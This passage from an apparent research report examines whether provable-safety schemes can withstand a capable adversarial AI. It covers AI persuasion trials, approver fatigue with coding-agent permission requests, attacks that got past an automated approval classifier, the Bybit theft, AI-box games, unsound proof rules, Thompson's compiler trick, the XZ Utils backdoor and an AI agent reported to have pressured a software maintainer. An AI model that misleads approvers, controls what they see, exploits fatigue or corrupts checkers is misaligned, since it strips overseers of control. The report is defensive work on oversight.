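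Nobody seems to have measured that lower figure, and measuring it would do more than anything else to settle whether auditing works. An experiment could start with specifications whose intended meaning the experimenters have already fixed. A capable AI system would alter some of them to permit a particular forbidden outcome, while trying to keep the change from being noticed. The rest would stay unaltered so that auditors couldn't succeed by rejecting everything. Professional auditors would then check the specifications with a realistic amount of time and the best available tools. In some trials, the AI system that planted the fault would also help the auditors.

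In the closest existing study, by Siu and colleagues, readers passed most of the specifications that allowed a loss, even though nobody had designed those specifications to deceive. Professionals might do far better. But even if they caught all of 100 faults planted by an AI system, the experimenters could be 95% confident only that the true miss rate was below about 3%, and only against that system. They would therefore need to repeat the experiment with stronger and stronger systems. A detection rate that stayed high as the systems improved would be evidence for relying on audited specifications. If the rate fell steadily, auditing would offer the least protection against superintelligence, which provable safety is supposed to stop.

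## Whether a more capable system can mislead the people who approve

Even a perfect specification won't help if an approver consents to something they should have refused. The hospital supervisor who signs for a larger dose doesn't need to read a formula, but relies on a chart, a screen and perhaps an AI system's advice to decide whether tonight's patient should have 200 units. Critics of provable safety assume that a capable enough adversary can influence such decisions. Nobody can test this assumption on a superintelligence, but researchers have measured how well existing AI systems persuade people and how carefully people review what they approve.

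### AI systems against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically lasting 14 minutes, with a person or an AI system trying to persuade them, and rated the statement again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics. The table shows how much further each kind of persuader moved people's ratings than the control chat did.

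| Persuader | Experience and preparation | Shift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 career conversations, and a week's notice of the topics | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | Roughly the top tenth of 1,154 entrants | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | Semi-finalists or better in major international competitions, with eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
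| Debaters who returned for coaching | About eight more hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have said | 9.7 |
| AI systems | An instruction to argue from information | About 13 |

The debaters chose the topics, and the best persuaders in each expert group won prizes of up to £1,000. But when Hackenburg and colleagues estimated each person's persuasiveness separately, none of the 318 estimates from the first two experiments was higher than the AI average.

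A shift of 13 points would take an average participant from 40, which is mild disagreement, to 53. It doesn't mean the AI changes the decisions of 13% of people. Among participants who initially opposed the statement, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a person.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, an AI system raised the average gift by about 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years fundraising for the same charity raised it by about 7 pence.

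Five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. An approver has to stay convinced only until they sign, so the fading effect gives no protection when consent takes a minute. It might give some protection if the rules impose a long delay and the system can't communicate with the approver in the meantime.

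Earlier research was less clear. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found too little evidence to say whether language models or people persuade better overall, and results varied a lot between the studies it covered. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that early systems were no more persuasive than people on average. Their result is about recent models in live text conversations with strangers, so someone the listener already knows and trusts might be more persuasive than any of the experts they tested.

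### Why the AI systems won

The advantage seems to come mostly from how much an AI system can say. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across the human and AI groups, those that made more claims persuaded more, whether or not the claims were accurate.

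Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had already looked for the causes in a much larger trial, with 76,977 people in Britain and 707 political issues. Training a model with ten times as much computing power made it about 1.6 points more persuasive. Telling a model to argue from facts and evidence, rather than just to be persuasive, added 2.3 points. The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version. The two were thought to be the same size, so the difference presumably came from later training.

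Giving the models information about the listener added surprisingly little, less than half a point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. This counts against the fear that an AI system would win over approvers by tailoring its arguments to each of them. However, the models in the 2025 trial had only details such as the listener's age, party and reasons for their opinion. A system that had read an approver's email for five years would know far more, and none of these trials tested anything close to that.

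Accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. When the newer GPT-4o was told to argue from facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, against an average of 16%. The inaccuracy may just be a by-product of making so many claims, because telling one model to invent information did not make it more persuasive.

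Listeners in the 2026 trial were bad at noticing false claims. Their sense that the persuader had lied had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were false. An approver with time and a good fact-checker could do better, but checking facts doesn't reveal what a system has left out, such as the second dose missing from the pump's test cases.

Evidence also made AI systems more persuasive about how to vote. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had AI systems argue for candidates before three national elections. In Canada, a conversation with a system supporting Pierre Poilievre raised the share of participants who intended to vote for him by 7.2 percentage points, but by only 2.5 when the system was told to avoid facts and evidence. In the United States, the corresponding gains were about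 two points for Kamala Harris and one and a half for Donald Trump.

### Questions with right answers

An approver differs from a study participant paid £12 an hour to chat about politics. The approver's decision often has a right answer, and the approver has relevant training, will have to account for a mistake and can usually ask for more time. These differences should help, but existing experiments suggest that starting with the right answer, or having years of experience, is far from complete protection.

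Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked people 30 questions about physics, probability and similar subjects. One was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant. In one experiment, the assistant argued either for the right answer in all of the first four conversations or for the wrong answer in all four. Some participants found out the right answer after each conversation, and others never did.

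In the fifth conversation, the assistant always argued against an answer that the participant had got right and felt very sure of. The table shows how often it changed their mind.

| Assistant's record in the first four conversations | Participants learned the right answers | Participants didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, people followed an assistant that had been wrong every time about as readily as one that had been right, with no significant difference between the two. With feedback, they learned to distrust the bad assistant, but two-thirds of those with a good assistant gave up a correct answer on its advice.

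Many of the decisions approvers make produce no clear feedback. A patient who survives after receiving 200 units might have needed them, or might have survived without them. Even where feedback exists, an adversary willing to wait could give excellent advice on every decision that people can check and lie only once, about a decision they can't check.

The participants had little at stake, and the questions were deliberately confusing. Some false claims were also hard to defend. One question was when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day was half its day-10 size. The answer is day 9, and assistants that had to argue for day 5 gave up 54% of the time, presumably because the doubling is easy to check mentally. An approver who can work out the answer independently is much better placed than one who has to judge which argument sounds better.

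Automation bias is undue reliance on a machine's advice, and doctors have it too. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% and 46% correctly. Experience helped a great deal, but wrong suggestions still led experts into error more than half the time, even with no argument behind them.

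Asking the system for its reasons may not help. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and can make people trust a wrong recommendation more. It also reports that people defer more when advice is harder to check. This is a problem for approvers, because they most need advice when they can't easily check it.

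Doctors don't always defer to AI, though. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it 74%. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, so those with access evidently left a lot of good advice unused. In a trial with real patients, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no detectable change in physicians' notes when a chatbot had helped prepare the consultation. This trial shows that doctors don't simply copy whatever an AI system gives them, but because the chatbot was meant to help, it doesn't show that they would resist one that wasn't.

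### How carefully people approve

Millions of people now approve AI systems' actions every day. Coding agents, which write and run programs on a user's computer, often ask permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests.

Most of the requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one ordinary request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. About 17% refused when it came early in the session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests. Nobody had disguised the command or argued for it. An adversary that needed only one bad command approved could have waited until the tester was bored late in the session.

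Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, because it was announcing a feature that replaces most requests with an automatic check. The testers were also working in an environment set up for the study, where a dangerous command could not damage anything of theirs. A supervisor who will have to explain a patient's death should be more careful. Even so, 13.6% is very low, and it would have to be much higher before anyone would want to rely on it.

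In the same data, however, users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for whole tasks. They may have rejected many over taste rather than safety, but they were clearly reading the plans. This supports Omohundro's preference for having people set rules in advance rather than approve actions one by one. It also suggests that hospitals should keep use of the pump's override rare.

People also approve things they can't evaluate. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents damaging people's files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had set the agent to proceed without asking, in 31 the request was uninformative, and some cases involved both. For example, a request to run a program called setup.py looks routine but doesn't show what the program will do.

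*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information someone needs to judge an agent's action may lie outside the action. On the hospital ward, a supervisor might approve 50 units at 2:00, and a colleague who has just come on duty might approve another 50 at 2:05. Each request is reasonable on its own. The colleague needs to know about the earlier dose to see the danger, so an adversary only has to keep that dose off the screen.

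Refusing doesn't always settle the matter either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents denied permission look for another route. Users often want this, but it can feel like overreach when they objected to the whole idea and not just to one way of doing it. The study also warns against reading repeated approvals as growing trust, since they may come from fatigue or pressure to deliver.

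Anthropic's solution is to let another AI system do most of the approving. This system blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the same test, and it doesn't get tired. But attackers can study it. When the company Apollo Research designed attacks to get past the automatic check, the check initially missed 12% of them, and it still missed 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic recommends that people continue to review high-stakes changes. Tegmark and Omohundro could add that nobody has proved anything about such a check, so a superintelligence might find a way around it that no tester has thought of.

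### Three signatures and a false screen

On 21 February 2025, thieves stole more than $1.4 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) calls it the largest cryptocurrency theft ever recorded. Bybit had kept the money in a multi-signature wallet, which required at least three Bybit approvers to sign each transaction. At least three approvers signed the transaction that allowed the theft.

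The thieves had tampered with the software that displayed transactions for approval, so the approvers thought they were making a routine transfer between two of the company's own wallets. Their signatures instead authorised a change that gave the thieves control of one of the wallets. According to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, signed last and said shortly afterwards that everyone had seen the correct address.

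Check Point Research's *The Bybit Incident* stresses that the thieves exploited no flaw in the wallet's own code. The rule they had to satisfy was, in effect:

pay out only if at least 3 approvers have validly signed this transaction.

The three signatures satisfied the wallet's rule. Someone could have proved beforehand that the wallet always obeyed this rule, and the proof would still be valid. Requiring three signatures gave little more protection than requiring one, because all the approvers relied on the same false display.

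A better specification could have required the screen to show exactly what the signature covered. A proof of that would have to include the display software, which would become part of the trusted base, and the approvers would still have to understand what they saw. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites research showing a similar weakness in AI agents, where the action a user approves can differ from the one the agent carries out.

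The thieves did this without a superintelligence and without persuading anyone. The approvers weren't gullible, and even someone immune to every argument would have signed. Dalrymple's rule about which arguments to accept from a superintelligence would not have helped, because the thieves didn't offer any arguments. An adversary that can control what approvers see may not need to persuade them.

### The AI-box games

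The idea that a superintelligence could persuade anyone to let it out is much older than these experiments. In 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky set out to answer people who thought it would be enough to keep such a system in a sealed computer. In each game, he played the AI in a text conversation of at least two hours with a gatekeeper who had said beforehand that nothing could persuade them to release it. To win, the gatekeeper only had to keep refusing. Yudkowsky played two games that year, and both gatekeepers let him out. He later played three more for larger sums of money and lost two.

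Yudkowsky never revealed what he had said, which is partly why the games made an impression and also why they are poor evidence. Nobody else can tell whether his argument would work on a real gatekeeper or only in a game. He could have argued, for example, that losing would teach people to take the danger seriously. The gatekeepers were volunteers from a small circle interested in the subject, and they knew that no actual AI would escape. Even in a properly run trial, two wins out of two would be weak evidence, since they are compatible with a true success rate of about 22%.

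The games do count against the claim that nobody who firmly intends to refuse will ever give in. Jones and colleagues' participants gave up correct answers they had felt sure of, which is better evidence against a similar kind of confidence.

### How far persuasion could go

A superintelligence might be able to persuade almost anyone of almost anything. In text, AI systems have already outperformed the best human persuaders they have been tested against, so persuasion is evidently not limited to what humans can do. The methods were fairly crude. In the 2025 trial, one technique had a model write at least 12 possible replies and sent whichever one a second model predicted would work best. That raised the effect of a model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9. An AI system that understood why people change their minds could presumably do much better.

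However, extrapolating from current models doesn't come close to a system that could persuade "almost anyone". If the 2025 result for computing power continued in a straight line, a typical model would need about 25 more tenfold increases in computing power to go from a 10-point effect to a 50-point one. Hackenburg and colleagues found no reliable relationship between size and persuasiveness among the leading commercial models. These results are a reason to doubt that larger chatbots will automatically become irresistible, but they are weak evidence about a superintelligence, which might persuade people in ways that chatbots don't.

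The listener may also limit how persuasive a system can be. If current systems persuade mainly by supplying more information, they will soon be limited by how fast people read, as a 294-word message already takes most people more than a minute. The 2025 paper mentions theories of communication on which human persuadability has hard psychological limits. Nobody knows whether persuading an approver is more like noughts and crosses, where no amount of intelligence can beat a careful opponent, or chess, where there is enough room for skill that computers beat everyone. It probably depends on the decision, and the sourdough question was close to noughts and crosses.

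An approver can also refuse to engage by deleting the message or leaving the room, whereas participants in persuasion trials agreed to have a conversation and were paid for it. Suspicion can also make people harder to persuade, as the title of *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) found that people were harder for an AI to persuade after an exercise where they played a language model in training.

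A simple warning is not enough. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants in Lin and colleagues' election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them, and many changed their minds anyway. Refusing to engage would mean turning down some justified requests. The Bybit thieves only needed approvers to look at some evidence, which any approver has to do before deciding.

The critics don't need the strong claim. Suppose only one supervisor in 20 would fall for a certain argument, and any one of 30 supervisors can sign. If their reactions are independent, there is about a 79% chance that at least one of them would fall for it, and an adversary that knew the staff well could go straight to that person. An adversary can also choose the moment and the subject, whereas researchers assign people and topics at random to make the comparison fair. On present evidence, it seems likely that a system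 somewhat more capable than today's could get a wrong approval from a large organisation that took only ordinary precautions. It is much less clear whether it could do so if each approver had independent evidence, enough time and few requests to consider.

An experiment with people who approve things for a living, such as hospital pharmacists, could narrow this down. Over several weeks, each participant would judge a small number of realistic requests for exceptions, half of which they ought to refuse. The experimenters would write the requests, so they would know the right answers. An AI system would support every request, so that participants couldn't succeed by doing the opposite of what it recommended. Participants would lose money for mistakes in either direction and would be free to take a day, phone a colleague or ignore the AI completely.

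The experimenters would compare four conditions:

- the approver sees the case records and hears nothing from the AI;
- the AI adds a written argument;
- the AI can hold a conversation with the approver;
- the AI can also choose which records the approver sees.

The increase in wrong approvals from the first condition to the third would measure the effect of persuasion, and the further increase in the fourth would measure the effect of controlling the evidence. Skilled human persuaders should replace the AI in some trials, to test whether AI systems still persuade better than humans when the listener is a professional with something to lose.

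As with the test of auditors, the experimenters would have to repeat this experiment with each new generation of models. If wrong approvals stayed rare in the first three conditions while the models improved, an organisation could concentrate on protecting its records and screens. If wrong approvals rose with every generation even when the approver's evidence was sound, protecting that evidence would not be enough, and the case for taking the decision away from approvers would be much stronger. A system that recognised the experiment might hold back from misleading approvers, so a low rate of wrong approvals would be less informative than a high one.

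## Whether the trusted base can be maintained without trusting its maintainers

A well-written specification and a careful approver can't guarantee safety if the machine that enforces the specification accepts a false proof. Maintainers, who repair, update or replace parts of the trusted base, can therefore undo the guarantee without changing the specification or asking anyone for an exception. The hospital's maintainers did this in good faith when they gave the pump's checker an arithmetic rule that was false for the pump's chip.

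### What the base holds and how big it is

| Part of the base | Who can change it | What a fault could do |
|---|---|---|
| Logical rules and axioms | The designers of the proof system | Make false statements provable |
| Proof checker | Its maintainers | Accept an invalid proof |
| Compiler and operating system under the checker | Outside suppliers | Alter the checker while its source code stays the same |
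| Chip and tamper sensors | The manufacturer, or anyone who can get at the device | Run code that the checker rejected |
| Keys and update process | Whoever holds the keys | Replace any of the other parts |

Tegmark and Omohundro's figure of 300 lines for Metamath covers only the checker. The Python interpreter that runs those lines is far longer, and a proof about a drug pump would also need a description of the chip that runs the pump's code.

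In *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003) tried to count every line of the trusted base. They built the smallest useful checker they could for a real job, running machine code on a Sparc processor only if it came with a proof of safety. Their count includes the description of the processor and the definition of safety, which belong to what this report has called the world model and the specification, but leaves out blank lines and comments.

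| Component | Lines |
|---|---|
| Checking the steps of a proof | 167 |
| Parser, which reads the axioms and definitions | 428 |
| Rest of the checking program | 208 |
| Axioms and definitions of logic and arithmetic | 295 |
| Description of the Sparc's instructions | 1,465 |
| Definition of safety | 105 |
| **Total** | **2,668** |

The part that decides whether a proof is valid makes up about 6% of the trusted base, and the description of the processor makes up 55%. Appel and colleagues write that "an accurate checker does no good if it checks the wrong theorem". They avoided library functions, which often have bugs, and kept the program short enough for someone to inspect in machine language.

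Widely used checkers are bigger. Van Doorn (2025), who disclaimed any great authority, informally estimated that Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs, has roughly 20,000 lines. He estimated that two independent checkers for Lean have 6,000 to 8,000 lines each.

The difference matters because longer programs have more faults. Appel and colleagues cite a finding that the first Java-enabled browsers averaged one security bug for every 3,000 lines. At that rate, their own trusted base would contain about one such bug, and Lean's kernel about seven. Browsers are a poor guide to proof checkers, which specialists write with great care, but even a very small base could easily contain a fault.

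Making the trusted base shorter can make it harder to read. Appel and colleagues could have dropped their 428-line parser by storing the axioms and definitions in the form the checker uses internally. People would then have had to read 22,270 numbered entries instead of 1,865 lines of logic. Appel and colleagues kept the parser, accepting more trusted code so that people could understand what the code was checking.

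### The error in Special J

Special J was a proof-carrying code system for Java programs, built by Necula, Lee and others at Cedilla Systems. One of its rules was false, and League (2002) reported in *A Type-Preserving Compiler Infrastructure* that nobody had noticed for more than three years.

The rule concerned method calls. A Java object contains a pointer to a table of methods, the procedures that work on objects of its class. To call the method toString on an object x, the machine code does three things:

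1. It finds x's table of methods.
2. It looks up the address of toString in the table.
3. It runs the code at that address and hands it x.

The third step is safe only if the code receives the object whose table it came from, or another object of exactly the same class. *Typed compilation of objects* (League, 2003) describes this as one of the subtle invariants that make objects work. Passing an object of a different class would be dangerous in the same way as giving a patient the dose on another patient's chart.

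In League's example, a program takes the toString method from an object, x, and runs it on another object, y. The program declares both as "Object", the most general class in Java, but they belong to different classes. In the position where x stores the address of an array, y stores an integer. The method is supposed to write 42 into x's array. When it runs on y, it treats the integer as an address and writes there. Whoever wrote the program chose the integer, so they can write to memory that the program should never touch.

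Special J's checker could accept a proof that such a program was safe. The checker worked correctly, because every step of the proof followed from its rules. The specification also covered this case, since the safety policy forbade exactly this kind of memory access. But the false rule made it possible to "prove" that the access would not occur.

Appel (2001), in *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*, explains that the designers of such systems proved the rules rigorously, but by hand, and that the published proofs sometimes covered simplified versions instead of the rules in use. The error came to light because League was building a rival compiler and needed to know precisely why method calls are safe. Wu, Appel and Stump (2003), in *Foundational Proof Checkers with Small Witnesses*, credit him, Zhong Shao and Valery Trifonov with showing that the rule was unsound. An adversary looking for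 a way in would also have had reason to study the rules closely, but would have had no reason to publish the flaw.

### Proving the rules instead of trusting them

To fix this, Appel stopped treating such rules as axioms. One rule in earlier systems was that if an address x points to a pair of values, the word at x has the type of the first value and the word at x + 1 has the type of the second. The checker accepted this rule without proof. In Appel's foundational proof-carrying code, a type is a set of values in the machine's memory, so the rule becomes a mathematical statement about memory. Anyone who wants to use it has to prove it from basic logic, arithmetic and the description of the processor.

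This would have ruled out both false rules. League's program is a counterexample to the rule in Special J, so that rule cannot be proved in a consistent logic. The maintainers would have had to derive the pump's rule of arithmetic from how the chip adds, and they could not have done so because the rule is false.

Appel's approach also removes the program that turns machine code into a formula, which took 23,000 lines in Special J. According to Wu and colleagues, the trusted code fell from about 26,000 lines to 2,668. Their later version also needs about 100,000 lines of mathematics to justify the typing rules, but the checker verifies this mathematics, so people don't need to read it.

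The early foundational proofs were impractically large, up to 1,000 times the size of the program. Wu and colleagues solved this by letting the code's producer send new checking rules along with a proof that the rules are sound. The checker verifies that proof once and then uses the rules as shortcuts. This added only 366 lines to the trusted base, and the new checker processed a program of 1,816 instructions in about two seconds.

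This design is the best available answer to whether anyone can maintain a trusted base without trusting its maintainers. A maintainer who wants to add a rule for checking programs has to prove the rule, so a dishonest maintainer is no more dangerous than a dishonest programmer.

But someone still has to choose the axioms, the definition of safety and the description of the processor without a proof. Some mistakes in the description do more harm than others. If it omits an instruction, the checker treats that instruction as illegal and rejects any program that might execute it, which is inconvenient but safe. If it wrongly specifies that numbers never wrap round, the maintainers can prove their false rule about the pump after all.

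The chip also has to behave as described. In 2003 Sudhakar Govindavajhala and Appel showed how to defeat Java's protections by heating a computer's memory chips with a lamp until a stored bit changed. Their program obeyed every rule but could take over the machine after about 70% of single-bit errors, and they noted that the same attack would work against proof-carrying code. Tegmark and Omohundro want sensors that provably detect every physically possible attack, but they list this as an unsolved problem.

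### Several checkers instead of one

Proving the rules correct doesn't protect against a bug in the checker. Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues wrote in 2020 that people had found on average one critical bug a year in Coq, one of the most widely used proof assistants. They considered its underlying theory very stable. The bugs arose because an efficient checker is complicated and its code relies on unstated assumptions that later changes can break. Maintenance was therefore a source of faults even without an adversary.

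One precaution is to run several checkers written by different people and accept a proof only if they all accept it. Adding another checker can then never let through a false proof that the others would have rejected. This is possible for Lean because the two independent checkers that van Doorn mentions, lean4lean and nanoda, are fast enough to check Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

Using proof checkers from different teams protects against corrupt maintainers as well as careless ones, since an adversary would have to influence several teams. It works better than adding approvers did at Bybit, where everyone relied on the same false display, because each checker can examine the whole proof independently and isn't subject to fatigue or flattery.

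The checkers all use the same axioms and the same statement of the theorem, so none of them would detect a wrong description of the chip. They may also share software. For example, lean4lean is written in Lean and depends on Lean's compiler, whereas nanoda is written in Rust.

Requiring agreement also gives each team a veto. If one checker wrongly rejects a valid program for the pump, the pump can't use the program until someone repairs the checker. After a few delays, the hospital might well ask for permission to ignore the checker that keeps rejecting programs, which is what an adversary that had got a bad program past the other checkers would want.

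### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's test

Reading a checker's source code isn't enough to know what the checker does, because the computer runs a compiler's translation of that code. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, showed how much this matters in his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust".

Suppose an attacker changes a compiler so that when it compiles the program that checks passwords, the compiled program also accepts a secret password. Anyone who reads the compiler's source code will see the change. So the attacker makes a second change, which causes the compiler to recognise its own source code and insert both changes when compiling it. The attacker compiles this version once and then deletes both changes from the source. The source code is now clean, but every compiler that people build from it with the altered compiler contains both changes.

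The same attack would work on a proof checker. The altered compiler could make the checker accept any proof that contained a certain sequence of numbers, and someone who read all 167 lines of source code that check proofs would find nothing wrong. Appel and colleagues' checker is partly protected because it is short enough for someone to examine the compiled version, but that person would still rely on other programs to display it.

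David A. Wheeler worked out a more practical test, diverse double-compiling, in a 2005 paper and a 2009 dissertation. Call the suspect compiler A, and suppose its suppliers say that they produced it by having it compile its own source code. The tester needs a second compiler, T, from somewhere else, and proceeds as follows:

1. Use T to compile the source code of A. Call the result B. It will not match A bit for bit, because T translates in its own way, but it should behave as the source code says.
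2. Use B to compile the same source code again. Call the result C.
3. Compare C with A.

If A behaves as its source code says, then A and C both come from compiling that source code with a compiler that behaves that way. They should therefore be identical, provided that compiling the same code twice always gives the same result. If A contains Thompson's tricks, the two will differ, because C will not contain them.

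T only has to compile this source code correctly and not contain a matching trick. It can be a poor compiler in other respects, or even contain other malicious code. To be sure of evading the test, an attacker would have to tamper with every compiler that a tester might choose. This would have been very difficult for a person in 1984. It might be easier for an AI system that contributed to dozens of compilers under different names, although a single compiler from before such systems existed could still expose the attack.

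Wheeler's test shows that a compiler matches its source code. If an attacker has put malicious code in the source itself, the test will still pass. So people still have to read the source or rely on a proof about it.

### Where the regress stops

A verified proof checker raises Abramson's old question of what verifies the verifier. In *A list of core AI safety problems*, Dalrymple proposes that any verifier running alongside a superintelligence should be fully verified. He says this creates no infinite regress because people can verify it by hand in a proof assistant such as Lean.

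He is right that the regress stops, for much the same reason McCarthy gave, but it stops at Lean, which the argument has to assume is sound. If Lean's kernel had a fault that let people prove false statements, someone could use it to "prove" that a bad verifier was correct. Lean can't rule this out itself. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency, and an inconsistent one can prove anything, including that it is consistent.

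The CakeML project, which builds compilers and proof checkers with machine-checked proofs of correctness, lists what its users must trust even so. According to CakeML's *Verified Proof Checking*, this includes:

- the formal definitions of the problem and of the programs that read the input;
- the model of the machine and its correspondence with the real one;
- the theorem prover HOL4, with its logic, its kernel and the computer it runs on.

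CakeML calls this a minimal trusted base of the highest standard. The claim seems fair, because CakeML has replaced trust in many separate checkers with trust in one prover that many people have examined for years.

The Princeton researchers faced the same question after they had proved their typing rules. Princeton University's *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* page raises a hypothetical request for a proof that the proof checker is sound. The researchers responded by building the smallest and simplest checker possible, using the best-established methods in the literature, so that the chain of proofs ended with a program short enough to read.

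That is a reasonable place to stop, but it needs protection because people can change it. Lean is harder to protect than the Princeton checker. As van Doorn understood it, Lean's kernel wasn't designed to be as small as possible, and the line between the kernel and the rest of Lean isn't entirely sharp. A rule requiring special review for kernel changes is hard to enforce if people disagree about which files belong to the kernel.

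### Maintainers as targets

In March 2024, Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logging in to one of his computers took about half a second longer than it should. He traced the delay to XZ Utils, a free set of compression tools included in most versions of Linux. Someone had hidden a backdoor in it that would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on affected machines. When he exposed the backdoor, it had reached only test versions and a few frequently updated releases of Linux.

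The attacker, using the name Jia Tan, had been contributing improvements since 2021. XZ Utils then had one maintainer, Lasse Collin, who was unpaid and had said that his mental health limited what he could do. In 2022, other accounts, probably fake, complained about how slowly he worked and urged him to share control. Collin gradually gave Jia Tan more responsibility, including the power to publish new versions. Jia Tan then hid the backdoor's code in files that looked like test data. The instructions that activated it were in the published packages but not in the public source code that reviewers would normally read.

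Persuasion trials measure what an AI system can do in a few minutes of conversation, but Jia Tan spent more than two years gaining one exhausted volunteer's trust, mostly by being helpful. Nobody has established who was behind the name. An AI system could do the same in hundreds of projects at once, and Tegmark and Omohundro's rule that AI may not write the proof checker would be hard to enforce against a contributor whom the maintainers knew only by email. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent under test had pressured a real open-source maintainer to accept code, and that the maintainer had refused.

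A proof checker should be easier to defend than XZ Utils, because the checker's maintainers have little reason to add features and people can reread its few hundred lines after every change. The maintainers could also freeze the program and reject all further contributions. This would stop a patient contributor like Jia Tan, but if someone later found an error like the one in Special J, the maintainers would have to leave it unfixed or end the freeze.

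For some changes, a proof can replace trust in whoever proposes them. If a maintainer writes a faster checker, the old one can check a proof that the new one accepts nothing the old one would reject. This works only if the old checker is sound. If the change repairs a fault in the old checker, an attacker may be able to use that fault to get a false proof past it, so people have to examine the repair themselves.

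Accommodating a new chip is harder still. Suppose the pump's manufacturer replaces a discontinued processor with one that handles large numbers differently. Somebody has to write a new description of the processor, and no proof about the old chip can show that this description is correct. In the Princeton system, the chip description made up more than half of the trusted lines. Engineers can test the new chip against its description and compare that description with one written by a second team. But they rely on the manufacturer's documents and their own test equipment, and an adversary that had tampered with both could get honest maintainers to accept a false description.

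## Whether the procedures for changing the rules can be secured

Provable safety requires a procedure for changing the rules, because a replacement processor needs a new description, a new drug needs a new dose limit, and a mistake in either needs correcting. An adversary that controls the procedure can change the rules, so it doesn't need to break them. Tegmark and Omohundro would put the procedure in a provable meta-contract so that nobody could bypass it, but somebody still has to decide what the procedure is.

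### Four ways to govern change

| Who can change the rules | For the hospital pump | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | The chip enforces the same dose limit for as long as the pump lasts | Errors become permanent |
| A few people | The chief pharmacist and two senior doctors decide | They become targets |
| Many people | All 2,000 members of staff vote | Voting is slow and open to mass persuasion |
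| A machine | An AI system revises the limit as evidence comes in | Trust moves to the machine's goals |

A rule that nobody can change makes most sense when it is simple and people understand the danger well. If the rule turns out to have a gap, like the one for repeated doses, the hospital can fix it only by buying different pumps. An adversary could then try to influence which pumps it buys.

Three approvers can meet the same afternoon and read all the evidence, but an adversary can also learn a great deal about each of them. With 2,000 voters, the adversary has to persuade more people, although perhaps not many more. If 1,040 voters oppose a change and 960 support it, 41 have to switch for it to pass. Each voter has almost no chance of deciding the result, so has little reason to study the proposal closely, while an AI system can talk to all 2,000 at once. Requiring a two-thirds majority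 would raise the number who have to switch to 374, but it would also block many good changes.

A machine could decide whether to accept a rule change by a fixed test, such as whether the proposed rule follows from a broader one. That is predictable, but nobody can change the broader rule, so any error in it is permanent. If the machine uses its own judgement, people have to trust its goals, and provable safety was supposed to make that trust unnecessary. This option would be less dangerous if Dalrymple's recent optimism about the values of AI models is justified.

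### Who may update the rules on AI chips

Three reports that ARIA commissioned in 2025 show how a real design might combine these options. The first, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), develops an idea from Dalrymple, a co-author. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors the chip and can block work that breaks the rules. For example, it might halt a large training run unless the model passed certain safety tests. The chip's owner, a quorum of states, or anyone in between could hold the power to set the rules.

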